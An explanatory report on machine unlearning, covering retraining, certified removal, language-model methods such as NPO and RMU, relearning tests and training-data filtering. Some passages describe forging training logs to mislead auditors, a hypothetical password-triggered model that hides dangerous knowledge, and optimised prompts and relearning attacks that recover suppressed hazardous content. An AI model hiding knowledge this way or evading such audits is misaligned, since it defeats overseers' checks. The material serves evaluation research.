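Suppose a simple model is the mean of 2, 4, 6, 8 and 30, which is 10. Its developer has kept the sum, 50, and the count, 5. To delete the 30, she subtracts 30 from the sum and 1 from the count. The new mean is 20/4 = 5, the same as she would get by starting again with the other four numbers. This would be just as easy with a million numbers. If she had kept only the mean, she couldn't do it, because she wouldn't know the count. Eleven numbers can also have a mean of 10, and deleting a 30 from those would leave a mean of 8.

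Most modern models learn in steps, and each step depends on the earlier ones. Suppose a model has one weight that starts at 0 and moves halfway towards each training number in turn.

| Training data | Start | After 4 | After 10 | After 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4, 10, 6 | 0 | 2 | 6 | 6 |
| 4, 6 | 0 | 2 | (not used) | 4 |

The 10 moved the weight from 2 to 6, a step of 4. If the developer subtracts that step from the final weight, she gets 2, but retraining without the 10 gives 4. In the original run, the last number, 6, didn't move the weight because the weight was already at 6. Without the 10, the 6 would have moved the weight from 2 to 4. Subtracting the step removes the 10's immediate effect but not its effect on later learning.

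The developer can correct for this here because the rule is simple. Each new number halves the effect of everything before it, so 2 of the original 4 is left at the end, and subtracting that from 6 gives 4. In a large network, the effect of one example on later steps depends on all the weights at each of those steps, and the developer has no such shortcut.

### Retraining, stored sums and shards

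Full retraining is exact, but the developer has to keep the full dataset, as *Near-Optimal Machine Unlearning Utility for Smooth Strongly Convex Losses* (2026) points out. Someone also has to find the unwanted material, which is hard if that means every reference to Harry Potter in a trillion words of text. Liu suggests that companies collect deletion requests and deal with them together the next time they retrain.

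Even exact unlearning can leave a model able to do much of what it did before. In *MUBox*, Li, Thuraisingham and Wei (2025) trained a small network to sort pictures into ten classes, then retrained it without 1,000 of the 5,000 training pictures in one class. The retrained network still labelled 93.4 per cent of the removed pictures correctly, because it had learned from the other 4,000. When they removed the whole class, the retrained network labelled none of its pictures correctly.

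Yinzhi Cao and Junfeng Yang introduced machine unlearning in 2015 with a method that works like the mean example. The method applies to models that depend on their training data only through certain sums. A simple spam filter needs only counts of how often each word appears in spam and in ordinary mail. To unlearn a message, the developer subtracts its words from the counts and recalculates the filter. This is fast and exact, but it doesn't work for deep networks because what they learn, like the moving weight, can't be reduced to a few fixed sums.

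A later method, SISA, makes retraining cheaper by dividing the training data into separate parts, called shards. The developer trains one model on each shard and combines their answers. To delete an example, she retrains only the model whose shard contained it. With five shards, that should take about a fifth of the work. Another approach, amnesiac machine learning, stores the change that each batch of training data makes to the weights and later subtracts the changes from batches that contained deleted examples. Li, Thuraisingham and Wei tested both on the 1,000 deleted pictures:

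| Method | Accuracy on new pictures | Time compared with full retraining | Extra storage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full retraining | 93.0% | 100% | none |
| SISA, five shards | 83.8% | 96.5% | 0.22 GB |
| Subtracting stored changes | 69.0% | 39% | 428 GB |

SISA saved almost no time, probably because 1,000 pictures chosen at random would be spread over all five shards, so every model needed retraining. It would save much more time on a single deletion. Accuracy was lower even before any deletion because sharding left each model only a fifth of the data to learn from. Subtracting stored changes is wrong for the same reason as subtracting 4 from the moving weight, and it also removes what the network learned from the other pictures in the same batches.

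### Certified removal

Guo and colleagues' own method changes the weights in one step, using this formula:

new weights = old weights + H⁻¹Δ

Δ measures how the deleted example was pulling on the weights, and H measures how firmly the remaining data hold them in place. In the mean example, the 30 is 20 above the mean and pulls it upwards, while the other four numbers hold it in place. The step therefore lowers the mean by 20/4 = 5, which is correct. The step is exact for linear models that minimise squared error, as the mean does. For other linear models, such as linear spam classifiers, it leaves an error that shrinks as the training set grows.

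Even a tiny error in unlearning can reveal that the deleted example was in the training data. Guo and colleagues describe a model in which each training example affects its own weight, which is exactly 0 if the model was never trained on that example. If unlearning reduces the weight to 0.001, the model is extremely close to a retrained one, but anyone who sees the weight knows that the example was in the data. To prevent this, the developer adds a random term during training that is large enough to hide the error.

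The method's random term can reduce accuracy, and errors add up over repeated deletions. The computation needed for each deletion grows with the cube of the number of weights, so doubling their number multiplies it by eight. For a model with a billion weights, H would be a table with a billion rows and a billion columns.

Certified removal also isn't guaranteed to work for deep networks, where H changes with the weights. Li, Thuraisingham and Wei tried a related one-step method on their image network. It took about 1 per cent as long as retraining, but the network still labelled every deleted picture correctly. Other approximate methods worked on one task and failed on another. One called SSD almost matched retraining when the researchers deleted a whole class, with 83.8 per cent accuracy against 84.2. When they deleted 1,000 pictures from across all the classes, SSD reduced accuracy to 50.1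 per cent, compared with 92.9 per cent after retraining.

Developers can instead train the model with differential privacy, which limits how much any single example can affect it. If the limit is strict enough, there is nothing to remove, but most models trained this way are much less accurate.

*Sequential Subspace Noise Injection Prevents Accuracy Collapse in Certified Unlearning* (2026) gives a reason to doubt that a certified unlearning method could be both fast and completely general. Suppose a method could turn any starting weights into a good model in a fixed number of steps. A developer could then use it to train a model from random weights, so it couldn't be much faster than retraining. This reasoning isn't a proof, because it relies on the assumption that training a slightly worse model takes about as long as training the original.

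### Unlearning in language models

A large language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, choosing each according to probabilities it calculates from the text so far. Training raises the probability of the text in the training data. The simplest way to make a model unlearn a passage is to train it to lower that passage's probability instead. Researchers call this method gradient ascent.

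Gradient ascent can ruin the model if it continues for too long. In *LLM Unlearning with LLM Beliefs* (2025, ICLR 2026), Li, Wang and colleagues used it on a model that had learned facts about invented authors. When asked what one author's parents did for a living, the model only repeated the word "always". The model got a perfect score on the usual measures of forgetting because its output no longer resembled the original answer.

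Negative preference optimization (NPO), a method from 2024, reduces this risk by pushing less hard as the unwanted text becomes less likely. With its main setting at 1, the push is a fifth as strong as at the start once the text's probability has fallen to a ninth of its original value. Developers usually also train the model on text they want it to keep. Xu and colleagues report that giving this second kind of training more weight improved both forgetting and general ability up to a point, beyond which it made forgetting worse.

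RMU, another 2024 method, changes the model's weights so that dangerous text produces meaningless internal representations (the numbers the model calculates between input and output), while other text produces nearly the same ones as before. Li, Wang and colleagues tested it with multiple-choice questions about hazardous biology, where guessing would score about 25 per cent. RMU reduced the model's score from 64 to 29 per cent, while its score on a test of general knowledge fell only from 58 to 55.

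Which method looks best depends on what the developer wants to protect. In one comparison that Xu and colleagues describe, RMU suppressed memorised text more thoroughly than SimNPO, a variant of NPO, but SimNPO scored higher on a combined measure of forgetting, privacy and general ability. A third method scored higher than SimNPO when the researchers left privacy out of the measure.

Knowledge editing changes a single association, such as who runs a particular company. It is useful for outdated facts because a new answer can replace the old one. But as Xu and colleagues note, an edit counts as removal only if someone checks that the old association no longer influences the model. If there is no correct replacement, the developer has to choose one. Liu asks what a model should say about who Joe Biden is, if not a politician. To make a model unlearn Harry Potter, researchers have had GPT-4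 write alternative text in which, for example, Potter studies baking instead of magic. If the model learns this version, it has only replaced one set of claims with another.

It can also be unclear how much to remove. Liu asks whether a model that unlearns Biden should also unlearn the colour of his cat. PISCES, a more recent method, is designed to find the parts of a network that represent a concept and edit only those. In tests on two families of models, it damaged other knowledge less than the methods it was compared with. However, it can miss parts of the concept that its tools fail to separate from other content.

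Developers can also leave the weights unchanged and use hidden instructions to make the model respond as if it had no information about a subject. This works best for famous subjects, because the model must contain enough information about a subject to avoid it convincingly. The instructions only suppress the content, which returns as soon as they are removed. An instruction not to reveal an obscure person's address would also have to include the address, which could then leak.

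### The squeezing effect

Lowering the probability of one sentence can raise the probability of others that mean the same thing. Li, Wang and colleagues call this the squeezing effect. It happens because the probabilities of all possible answers must add up to 1, so lowering one raises others.

Suppose a model has learned that an invented author writes in English, and that it gives these probabilities when someone asks about her language:

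| Answer | Before | After unlearning the first answer |
|---|---|---|
| "She typically writes in English" | 0.90 | 0.10 |
| "She mainly writes in English" | 0.06 | 0.54 |
| "She writes in French" | 0.02 | 0.18 |
| All other answers | 0.02 | 0.18 |

Here the other answers share the lost 0.80 in proportion to their earlier probabilities. The exact sentence is now one-ninth as likely, but the probability that the model answers "English" in one of these two ways has fallen only from 0.96 to 0.64.

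Li, Wang and colleagues found a real case much like this. After NPO, the probability of a model's original answer about the language one author writes in fell from 0.98 to 0.06, and standard scores suggested that the unlearning had worked. The model now answered, "She mainly writes in English."

To find out whether this was typical, they collected many of the original model's possible answers and sorted them by probability. A second language model rated the most probable ones as closest in meaning to the answer they wanted to remove. Both gradient ascent and NPO at first made these close alternatives more likely. Under gradient ascent their probability later collapsed along with everything else, but under NPO it stayed high. The NPO model's answers were also much closer to the original ones than those of a model retrained without the data.

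The comparison with retraining matters because the right probability for "English" isn't zero. A model never trained on data about this author might still answer "English", since many authors write in it. Just as Karen should return to her earlier confidence in her scientific ability, the model should return to the answers it would have given without the data, rather than avoid "English" altogether.

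Li, Wang and colleagues' remedy is to have the model generate its own most confident answers and then make those less likely, along with the original answer. On the smallest model they tested, this raised a combined score for forgetting and general ability from 0.58 with NPO to 0.61, compared with 0.64 for retraining. The gain is modest, and the method can only suppress alternatives that the model happens to produce.

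### The same weights from different data

The moving weight ended at 6 after training on 4, 10 and 6, but it would also have ended at 6 after training on 4, 6 and 8. So if unlearning the 10 only required a weight that training without a 10 could produce, the original model would already meet that requirement, and its developer would not have to change anything.

*On the Necessity of Auditable Algorithmic Definitions for Machine Unlearning* (Thudi, Jia and colleagues, 2021) showed that neural networks have the same problem. Networks usually learn from small batches of examples and respond to the average of each batch. A batch containing 4 and 10 would pull the moving weight towards 7, and so would a batch containing 6 and 8. A dishonest company could therefore replace every batch in its training log that contains your data with another that has almost the same effect, and present the edited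 log as proof that it never used your data. Thudi and colleagues call this forging. They proved that suitable batches exist for the standard way of training networks, and their experiments produced close matches on ordinary datasets. They concluded that a company cannot prove it has unlearned something by showing its weights or a training log, and that an auditor has to check the procedure itself.

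Later work suggests that forgeries would be hard to hide. Repeating a training step on different hardware gives slightly different results because of rounding, so an auditor has to tolerate small errors. Suliman, Halimi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a Re-evaluation of Data Forging Attacks in Practice*, found that the errors from existing forgeries were often several orders of magnitude larger than these rounding errors. A perfect forgery is possible in principle, but it may require invalid data, such as an image with pixels brighter than the maximum value. *The Measure of Deception* (2025) adds that batches suitable for forging make up an extremely small share of possible data, so an auditor could look for batches that seem unnatural.

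These replies make fraud harder, but they don't affect Thudi and colleagues' point about definitions. Even if a model's weights could have come from other data, they may still have come from yours. Certified removal avoids this problem by comparing what the developer's actual procedure would produce with what retraining would produce. But someone with only the finished model can't check which procedure the developer used.

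### Whether unlearning can match retraining

Many methods for language models use only the trained model and the data to be deleted, because processing the rest of the training data again would take too much computation. Two recent results show that such methods can't always match retraining.

Yu, He and colleagues (2025), in *On the Impossibility of Retrain Equivalence in Machine Unlearning*, showed that the outcome can depend on the order in which a model learned things. The moving weight has the same problem. If it learns from 4, 6 and 10 in that order, it ends at 7 instead of 6. Without the 10, it would end at 4 in either case. Now suppose both developers use a simple form of gradient ascent, in which each step moves the weight away from 10 by half its current distance:

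| | Trained on 4, 10, 6 | Trained on 4, 6, 10 | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before unlearning | 6 | 7 | 1 |
| After one step | 4 | 5.5 | 1.5 |
| After two steps | 1 | 3.25 | 2.25 |

One unlearning step happens to make the model on the left match the retrained model exactly. No number of steps does this for the other model, and the gap between the two grows by half with each step. Yu and colleagues proved that such a gap grows exponentially in a class of linear models with many weights, so the same unlearning procedure can't make both models match the retrained one.

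They then tested language models with about 1 to 14 billion weights. Each model learned from four datasets in turn: general instructions, facts about invented authors, mathematics and polite refusals of unsafe requests. Only the position of the refusals varied. When they used the same method to unlearn the refusals, models trained in different orders diverged within a few steps. For some models, the effect on mathematics scores differed by about 20 percentage points depending on the order. Refusals were usually hardest to remove when the model had learned them last. A smaller experiment tested the removal of one wording of an unsafe answer. Another wording of the same answer remained intact in four of six training orders, so the order may also affect how much squeezing occurs.

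The theorem and these experiments cover only methods that work from the deleted data. Yu and colleagues leave open whether a method could do better by using the retained data or by preparing for deletions during training.

*Why Forget-Only Unlearning Needs Memorization* (Radić, Singhal and Sanyal, 2026) explains what such preparation would require. Suppose an alarm learns from examples to go off at the lowest temperature labelled dangerous. It will be set to 30 degrees whether the dangerous temperatures are 30, 31 and 50 or 30, 45 and 50. If someone asks to delete the 30, the setting should move to 31 in the first case and 45 in the second. A method that has only the current setting and the deletion request can't determine which is right, because training did not keep the other temperatures.

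Radić and colleagues prove that this happens with several standard learning methods. For one common kind of classifier, no method that uses only the model and the deleted data can give a fixed guarantee for all datasets while leaving the model useful, even for a single deletion. Developers can avoid the problem by storing more information about the training data. For learners like the alarm, the amount needed grows at least in proportion to the number of deletions they must prepare for, and can be as much as the whole dataset. This is close to Gärdenfors's complaint about keeping track of reasons, since developers would have to store a great deal they might never use. It also works against the purpose of a privacy request, because developers would have to keep more information about everyone in the dataset in order to be able to delete anyone's data.

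### Content outside the weights

By 2026, many language models were part of larger systems that could search documents, store past conversations and use other software. Xu and colleagues point out that changing a model's weights does not delete copies held elsewhere in the system, or vice versa. In one study they describe, researchers removed a set of medical facts from both a model and its stored memory. Searches of the memory no longer found the facts, but the model still answered 73 per cent of the questions about them correctly. Some of those answers may have come from its other medical knowledge, much as the retrained image network could still label pictures it had never seen.

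Summaries cause a similar problem. Another team planted invented secrets in an assistant's stored conversations and then deleted the original records. While the assistant's earlier summaries of the conversations remained, the team could recover up to about a fifth of the secrets. They recovered roughly half as many when the assistant wrote new summaries after the deletion, and none when they also deleted the summaries or blanked out the secrets wherever they appeared.

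Most studies in the survey test whether the unwanted content seems to be gone and whether the model can still do other things. Far fewer test again after later training or other changes to the system, and the survey found little evidence that removal lasts.

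## How to tell removal from suppression

A person who can't recall something may still learn it again faster than someone who never knew it. In the 1880s the German psychologist Hermann Ebbinghaus used this to measure memories that he could no longer report. He learned rows of nonsense syllables by heart, waited, then learned them again and worked out how much effort the earlier learning had saved him. *Why Ebbinghaus’ savings method from 1885 is a very ‘pure’ measure* gives the formula:

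savings = (L − L_t) / L

L is the time or number of repetitions Ebbinghaus needed to learn a list, and L_t is what he needed to relearn it after a delay of length t. *Replication and Analysis of Ebbinghaus' Forgetting Curve* (Murre and Dros, 2015) gives the example of someone who needs 25 repetitions to learn a list and 20 to relearn it a day later. Her savings, (L − L_t)/L, are 5/25, or 20 per cent. If she needed 25 again, her savings would be 0.

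Dros repeated the experiment on himself. He spent 70 hours learning lists of 104 syllables and relearning them after intervals of 20 minutes to 31 days, and his results were similar to Ebbinghaus's. He first practised on 33 other lists, because people get better at memorising syllables with practice and this improvement would have looked like savings. A fair test compares relearning an old list with learning a new one at the same level of skill.

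The idea also applies to beliefs. If Karen sincerely says she has no opinion about her musical talent, but a teacher's praise raises her credence right back to 0.9 instead of the 2/3 it would have reached without the report, the report is still affecting her.

A response that has stopped sometimes returns without any new learning. The Russian physiologist Ivan Pavlov trained dogs to salivate at a signal that came before food, then repeated the signal without food until they stopped, which psychologists call extinction. After a rest, the signal made the dogs salivate again, although no food had followed it since. This return is called spontaneous recovery, and it shows that extinction had not erased what the dogs had learned.

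If a response doesn't appear in a test, that is only weak evidence that it was removed, because a suppressed response may not appear either. Suppose a removed response never appears and a suppressed one stays hidden nine times out of ten. If you initially think removal and suppression are equally likely, seeing no response raises your confidence in removal only from 50 to about 53 per cent. You would learn much more from a test that usually brings out suppressed responses.

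### What questions can show

Researchers usually test an unlearned model by asking it questions. If the model gives a correct answer that it couldn't have guessed or found in the question, it can still produce the content. A wrong answer is much weaker evidence that the content is gone. In *Eight Methods to Evaluate Robust Unlearning in LLMs*, Lynch and colleagues (2024) recommend also asking in other languages, using prompts designed to get round the model's restrictions, and looking for the knowledge inside the network.

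*K-Bench* (2026) points out that researchers who use methods that change a model's weights generally assume a question-and-answer test is enough to detect leftover knowledge. Experiments give several reasons to doubt this. *Unlearning Isn't Deletion* (2025) found that small changes near the output can distort a model's scores while leaving its internal features intact. In other cases, which Li, Wang and colleagues call spurious unlearning, the model only rewords the answer, as with the author who "mainly" writes in English.

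Multiple-choice tests can make a model seem to know more or less than it does. The usual test of dangerous knowledge, WMDP, has four options per question, so guessing should score 25 per cent. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) found that always choosing the longest option scored 46 per cent on the biology questions, so a model could do well above chance without knowing any of the biology. *Large Language Model Unlearning Under the Microscope* (Pal, 2025) reviewed twelve unlearning methods and found that multiple-choice scores often overstate the methods' success, because the scores don't measure what a model writes when it can answer freely.

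A model's score on multiple-choice questions also depends on how researchers read its answers. They can compare the probabilities of the letters A to D, compare the probabilities of the full answers, or let the model write a reply. In *Existing Large Language Model Unlearning Evaluations Are Inconclusive*, Feng, Xu and colleagues (2025) tested an unlearned model with a prompt that a computer had optimised to bring out hidden knowledge. The model scored 53.9 per cent on the biology questions when they compared the probabilities of the letters, but only 26.3 per cent when they checked its written replies.

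### Training on some facts and testing on others

Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, designed a test that works much like savings. They first defined removal. Suppose a model has learned that the World Health Organization was founded in 1948. Unlearning has removed this fact if the weights are not predictably different from what they would have been had the organisation been founded in 1949 and the model learned that instead. In symbols, I(U(θ), Y) = 0, where Y is the true answer, θ is the trained weights and U(θ) is the weights after unlearning. The mutual information, I, measures how much knowing one quantity helps to predict another.

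Nobody can calculate this for a large network, so Deeb and Roger estimate it in four steps:

1. Choose facts that the model knows and that do not imply one another.
2. Make the model unlearn all of them.
3. Train it again on most of them.
4. Test it on the rest.

Knowing when the World Health Organization was founded doesn't help work out the year of an unrelated event. So if retraining a model on some of the dates it seemed to have lost brings back the others, those others were probably still in the weights. The retraining can undo a general tendency to withhold dates without supplying the missing ones.

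Their main experiments used Llama 3, a language model with 8 billion weights, and four sets of facts. The first three sets covered the years of twentieth-century events, exam questions on a range of subjects, and WMDP questions with overlapping ones removed. The model already knew many of these facts from its original training. The fourth set contained randomly generated birthdays of invented people, which the researchers taught the model. For each set, they trained on 628 facts and tested on another 157.

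They tried three unlearning methods: RMU, training on random wrong answers, and a form of gradient ascent that also trains the model on material it should keep. The main results include only models that lost at most 5 per cent of their accuracy on the material to be kept. They then calculated a recovery rate, which is the unlearned model's accuracy on the test facts after further training, divided by the original model's accuracy after the same training.

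For facts from the original training, the recovery rate was at least 88 per cent with every method. Guessing accounts for some of this, but if the original model scores 68 per cent, an unlearned model that guesses among four options would have a recovery rate of only about 37 per cent. Even when Deeb and Roger used RMU so heavily that accuracy on the material to be kept fell to 25 per cent, further training still brought back most of the dates.

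Two checks support the test. In the first, a model that had never learned the invented birthdays was trained on some of them and scored at most 31.2 per cent on the others, so the training taught it little or nothing about those. In the second, the researchers built a model in which they knew the birthdays were hidden. They taught it the birthdays by changing only the first half of its layers, until it scored 98 per cent. They then made it unlearn them by changing only the second half, which left the layers that had learned the birthdays intact. Its score fell to 35 per cent, but further training raised it to 83 per cent, so the test detected the hidden facts.

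The ordinary experiment with birthdays gave a different result. The recovery rate was still high for RMU but below 35 per cent for the other two methods, which is close to chance. Facts that a model learned in a short final phase of training may be easier to remove than facts from its original training. If so, studies that teach a model invented facts and then delete them may overstate how well unlearning works. Deeb and Roger had only one dataset of this kind, so they left the question open.

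A low score after further training doesn't prove that the facts are gone. If a method hid each fact in a separate part of the network, training on some of them might not bring back the others. The test also needs facts that are independent of one another, which makes it hard to use for a skill such as programming.

### Results with newer methods

The 88 per cent figure comes from 2024. *Erase or Hide?* (2025) found a similar weakness in other models whose accuracy on the unlearned facts had fallen to 0. After training on a tenth of those facts, the model that recovered the most scored more than 60 per cent on the rest. Even training on 1,000 examples of general instructions brought back some of the content in most of the models. *Rethinking Benign Relearning* (2026) attributes this kind of recovery to harmless text whose sentences are structured like the unlearned ones.

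Some newer methods do far better. In *Collapse of Irrelevant Representations (CIR) Ensures Robust and Non-Disruptive LLM Unlearning*, Sondej and Yang (2025) compared 50 unlearning runs, dividing each at the point where the model's error on text it should keep had risen by 0.1 per cent. Unlearning done before that point survived further training, but later unlearning was usually reversible. Their method, CIR, tries to unlearn without raising that error.

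Xiao, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks*, combined CIR with a method of their own and repeated Deeb and Roger's test on Llama 3.1. The table shows accuracy on the facts left out of the further training:

| Facts | Original model | RMU, after further training | Best combination, after further training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Years of events | 68.4% | 64.3% | 30.9% |
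| Hazardous biology | 64.0% | 49.8% | 26.4% |
| Computer security | 57.6% | 54.6% | 31.6% |

If 25 per cent is chance, RMU left about 91 per cent of the original model's advantage over guessing on the years, and the best combination left about 14 per cent. The combination also lowered scores on a general knowledge test only slightly, from 65.1 per cent to between 63.8 and 64.7, whereas RMU lowered them to between 45.5 and 56.8.

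Xiao and colleagues explain the difference by where unlearning changes the model. A network represents text as long lists of numbers, and most of the variation in these lists lies along a few directions that many facts share. Ordinary unlearning mostly changes those shared directions. Training on a few facts restores them, and this brings back other facts too. In a simplified model of the process, the share of a change that further training reverses is about

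1 − e^(−cσ²T)

where σ² is the variance along a direction, T is the number of training steps and c is a constant. If training reverses 95 per cent of the change in one direction, it reverses only about 3 per cent in a direction with a hundredth of the variance. Their method therefore leaves the shared directions out of the calculation and makes its changes in the others.

These experiments tested resistance to further training, but not to prompts designed to bypass a model's restrictions. A method could also pass the test by hiding content better. A comment on *the case for unlearning that removes information from llm*, a post on the forum LessWrong, describes a hypothetical model that seems to have forgotten dangerous information but produces it when a prompt contains a password. If such a model also resisted further training, someone without the password might never find the information,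 even with full access to the weights.

### When the test teaches the model

Feng and colleagues argue that many tests can't distinguish leftover knowledge from knowledge that the test itself supplied. They used Phi-1.5, a small model that predates the fictional authors in a popular unlearning benchmark and so could not have learned anything about them. After training on 100 to 500 questions about some of these authors, it did significantly better on questions about others. The questions evidently shared patterns that helped it guess. If an unlearned model had improved in the same way, researchers might have concluded that it had retained knowledge of the authors.

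A prompt can also carry information. In an earlier study, other researchers optimised a string of 100 tokens that raised an unlearned model's score on about 1,300 biology questions to nearly 55 per cent. Feng and colleagues estimate that specifying that many correct answers takes about 1,430 bits:

1,300 × log₂ 4 × 0.55 = 1,430

A string of 100 tokens from a vocabulary of 32,000 can hold at most about 1,500 bits, which in principle is enough to contain the answers. It seems unlikely that this string did, because the researchers had optimised it on fewer than ten questions. But Feng and colleagues also produced a string using a model they had deliberately overtrained on the test. When they gave that string to the original version of the model, its score rose from 39.9 to 53.8 per cent. The original had not unlearned anything, so the improvement must have come from the string.

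Some recoveries are hard to explain this way. Feng and colleagues themselves cite a model that scored 64.4 per cent before unlearning, 29.9 per cent after RMU, and 62.4 per cent after training on five examples of material it was meant to keep. Five examples can't contain the answers to more than a thousand questions, so nearly all the knowledge must have still been in the model after RMU.

The best remedy is to give the same further training to a model that never had the content, and count only the difference between the two models' gains. If an unlearned model improves from 26 to 60 per cent and a model that never saw the material improves from 26 to 40, only the extra 20 points are evidence of leftover knowledge. *When Forgotten Facts Return* (2026) uses this comparison for models trained on knowledge graphs (databases of linked facts), because even models retrained without the deleted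 facts recover some of them. Dros needed his practice lists for the same reason.

Deeb and Roger could make this comparison for invented birthdays but not for historical dates, because nobody has a version of Llama 3 that never read about the twentieth century. Results from Xiao and colleagues provide some of the missing evidence. If training on some dates taught a model the others, their best unlearned model should also have improved a lot, but it reached only 30.9 per cent. It remains unclear whether their method also makes dates harder to learn.

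Feng and colleagues recommend that researchers limit and report how much information a test could add, and that they test the kinds of answer people will want from the model. The kind of answer tested can reverse the conclusion. In one of their comparisons, NPO seemed to reduce a model's knowledge when the model had to choose a letter, but to increase it when the model had to write the answer.

### Starting with fresh weights

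*Distillation Robustifies Unlearning* (Lee, Foote and colleagues, 2025) shows that a model's outputs can reveal little about what its weights retain. The researchers trained one small language model on English and Korean, and another on English alone. They then trained the bilingual model to imitate the English-only one until the two gave almost identical outputs, even on Korean text. Judged by its outputs, the bilingual model appeared to have unlearned Korean. But when the researchers trained both models on Korean, the bilingual model learned it much faster, showing large savings in Ebbinghaus's sense.

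They also trained a new model, starting from random weights, to reproduce the English-only model's outputs, a method called distillation. The new model later learned Korean about as slowly as the English-only model did. Distillation passes on only what appears in the outputs, so knowledge hidden in the original model's weights doesn't reach the new one.

A developer who had an English-only model would not need to unlearn Korean, so Lee and colleagues distilled models that had gone through ordinary unlearning. The new models were much slower to relearn the unwanted material than the models they were distilled from, and some were nearly as slow as a model trained without it. The result depends on how good the unlearning was. In an arithmetic test, distillation worked less well after RMU than after another method. RMU had left the model with 6.8 per cent accuracy on the unwanted problems and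 62 per cent on the ones it should keep, compared with 1.3 and 80 per cent for the other method.

They also developed a cheaper version called UNDO. It partly overwrites the unlearned model's weights with random noise, then repairs the damage by distillation:

new starting weights = (1 − α) × unlearned weights + αβ × noise

α controls how much of the old model is removed, and β controls the size of the noise. A larger α makes the unwanted material harder to relearn, but the model then needs more training to repair. At its strongest, UNDO made the material as hard to relearn as retraining on perfectly filtered data did, while using 60 to 80 per cent of the computation. Developers had to label only 0.01 per cent of the training data as wanted or unwanted.

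Those figures come from small models and artificial tasks. Lee and colleagues also applied UNDO to Gemma 2, a model with 2 billion weights. This made hazardous knowledge harder to relearn, but general knowledge scores fell by 4.88 per cent on average, and some other methods offered a similar trade-off. The team suspects that it did too little repair training, since it used only 0.015 per cent as much text as the original training.

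Developers can avoid having to remove material from a model by leaving it out of the training data from the start. O'Brien and colleagues trained several models with 6.9 billion weights from scratch, and for some of them they filtered text about dangerous biology out of the data. Their stricter filter removed about 8 per cent of the documents in the main phase of training and 9 per cent in the final phase. Filtering added less than 1 per cent to the computation, and the researchers saw no loss of unrelated abilities.

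After 10,000 steps of training on the material, about 300 million tokens of text, the filtered models had still learned little of it. That is more than ten times as much training as the methods applied after training could withstand. Training on unrelated text didn't increase the filtered models' hazardous knowledge at all, but it quickly undid circuit breaking, a method that scrambles a finished model's internal representations of unwanted text.

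The filtered models could still use the information when O'Brien and colleagues gave it to them, and did well on the questions when shown a passage containing the answer. Adding circuit breaking prevented this, but no combination of defences worked when the researchers both trained a model further and gave it the passage. They acknowledge that 10,000 training steps is not very many for a determined person with the right data.

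Researchers tried adding false biology to the training data, in case learning wrong answers would keep models from learning the right ones. This brought no clear benefit, and further training on the false text often raised the scores of models trained on filtered data. The researchers suspect that biology text, even when false, made the models better at exploiting clues in the questions.

Filtering seems to work better for facts than for general tendencies. Other studies have found that models trained without toxic text are sometimes easier to provoke into bad behaviour. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that precise facts come from a few documents, which a filter can catch, whereas rudeness doesn't require precise knowledge. Filtering also doesn't help a developer whose model has already learned the material, unless she trains a new one.

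### Content that the remaining data imply

Even a perfect filter may leave enough information to infer what it removed. If you delete the sentence giving someone's year of birth but keep one saying that she turned 30 in 2010, the year is still easy to work out. Language models can make inferences like this across separate training examples. In *Connecting the Dots*, Treutlein and colleagues (2024) trained models on five tasks in which the data only implied some piece of information. In one, the examples gave distances between an unnamed city and other places, and the trained model could say that the city was Paris. The models did this without writing out any reasoning, and GPT-4 did better than GPT-3.5.

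*Out-of-Context Abduction* (2025) describes models' related ability to use facts from earlier training to explain patterns in later data. It also cites evidence that models learn more from sources that other training data show to be reliable. So one document may affect what a model learns from others, as Karen's report affected how she interpreted the rhythm exercise.

A model retrained without the removed data could still infer the removed content from other data, so unlearning has not necessarily failed when content returns this way. Removing only a document may satisfy the person who withdrew it, but a developer who wants the model not to know a dangerous fact will have to find and remove everything that implies it.

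*Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think* (Bogen, Cooper and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes removing the influence of particular training data from limiting what a model produces, two aims that researchers and lawmakers often treat as one. Removal in this sense concerns the data, so a developer can achieve it and still have a model that can produce the content. In one example, developers used no copyrighted pictures of Mickey Mouse to train an image model. He appeared in the training data only in people's own photographs, but the model could still generate pictures of him.

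Deciding what to delete is also difficult. A developer who wants to stop a model from drawing Spider-Man might delete every official picture but miss pictures of children in Spider-Man costumes. If she deleted everything about comics, spiders and the colours red and blue, the model would lose far more than she intended.

Limiting outputs, by contrast, may leave the content in the weights. A filter that blocks pictures of Spider-Man must be able to recognise him, so the system as a whole still contains information about him. Bogen and colleagues think that a filter may satisfy some laws, but probably not one that requires a company to remove someone's data from training. Neither removing content nor limiting outputs can control what people do with outputs that look harmless.

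### What each result allows one to say

| Result | What one can say | What remains open |
|---|---|---|
| The model gives a correct answer that it could not have guessed or found in the prompt | The system can still produce the content | Whether the answer comes from the deleted data, other data or a stored document |
| The model fails one type of question | This type of question does not bring out the content | Whether another wording, language or format would |
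| The model fails many types of question | Ordinary use is unlikely to bring out the content | Whether further training would |
| Further training brings the content back, and nobody has tested a model that never had it | People can get the content from the model after that training | Whether the content was left over or the training taught it |
| Further training brings back more than a model that never had the content learns | At least some of the content was suppressed | How much unlearning removed |
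| The model relearns no faster than one that never had the content | The test found no leftover content, which is good evidence of removal | Whether a different test would find some |
| The developer retrained from scratch without the data | The deleted data no longer influence the weights | Whether the model can infer the content or find it elsewhere |

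## How far the comparison between beliefs and models holds

A model whose training file is gone is like Karen without her report. The other ways of trying to remove a belief also have counterparts in models:

| In a person | In a model |
|---|---|
| A belief whose evidence the person has lost | Weights whose training data the developer has deleted |
| A judgement that the belief should go | An instruction to disregard something |
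| A causal intervention, such as taking a drug | A change to the weights |

The comparison in each row makes sense only if models contain something similar enough to a belief, and researchers disagree about whether they do.

### Whether models have beliefs

How far the comparison holds depends partly on what it takes to have a belief. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) uses a practical test from the philosopher Daniel Dennett, under which a system has a belief to the extent that people can predict its behaviour by treating it as an agent with that belief. A stricter test requires an internal structure that represents what the system believes, such as a sentence in an inner language of thought.

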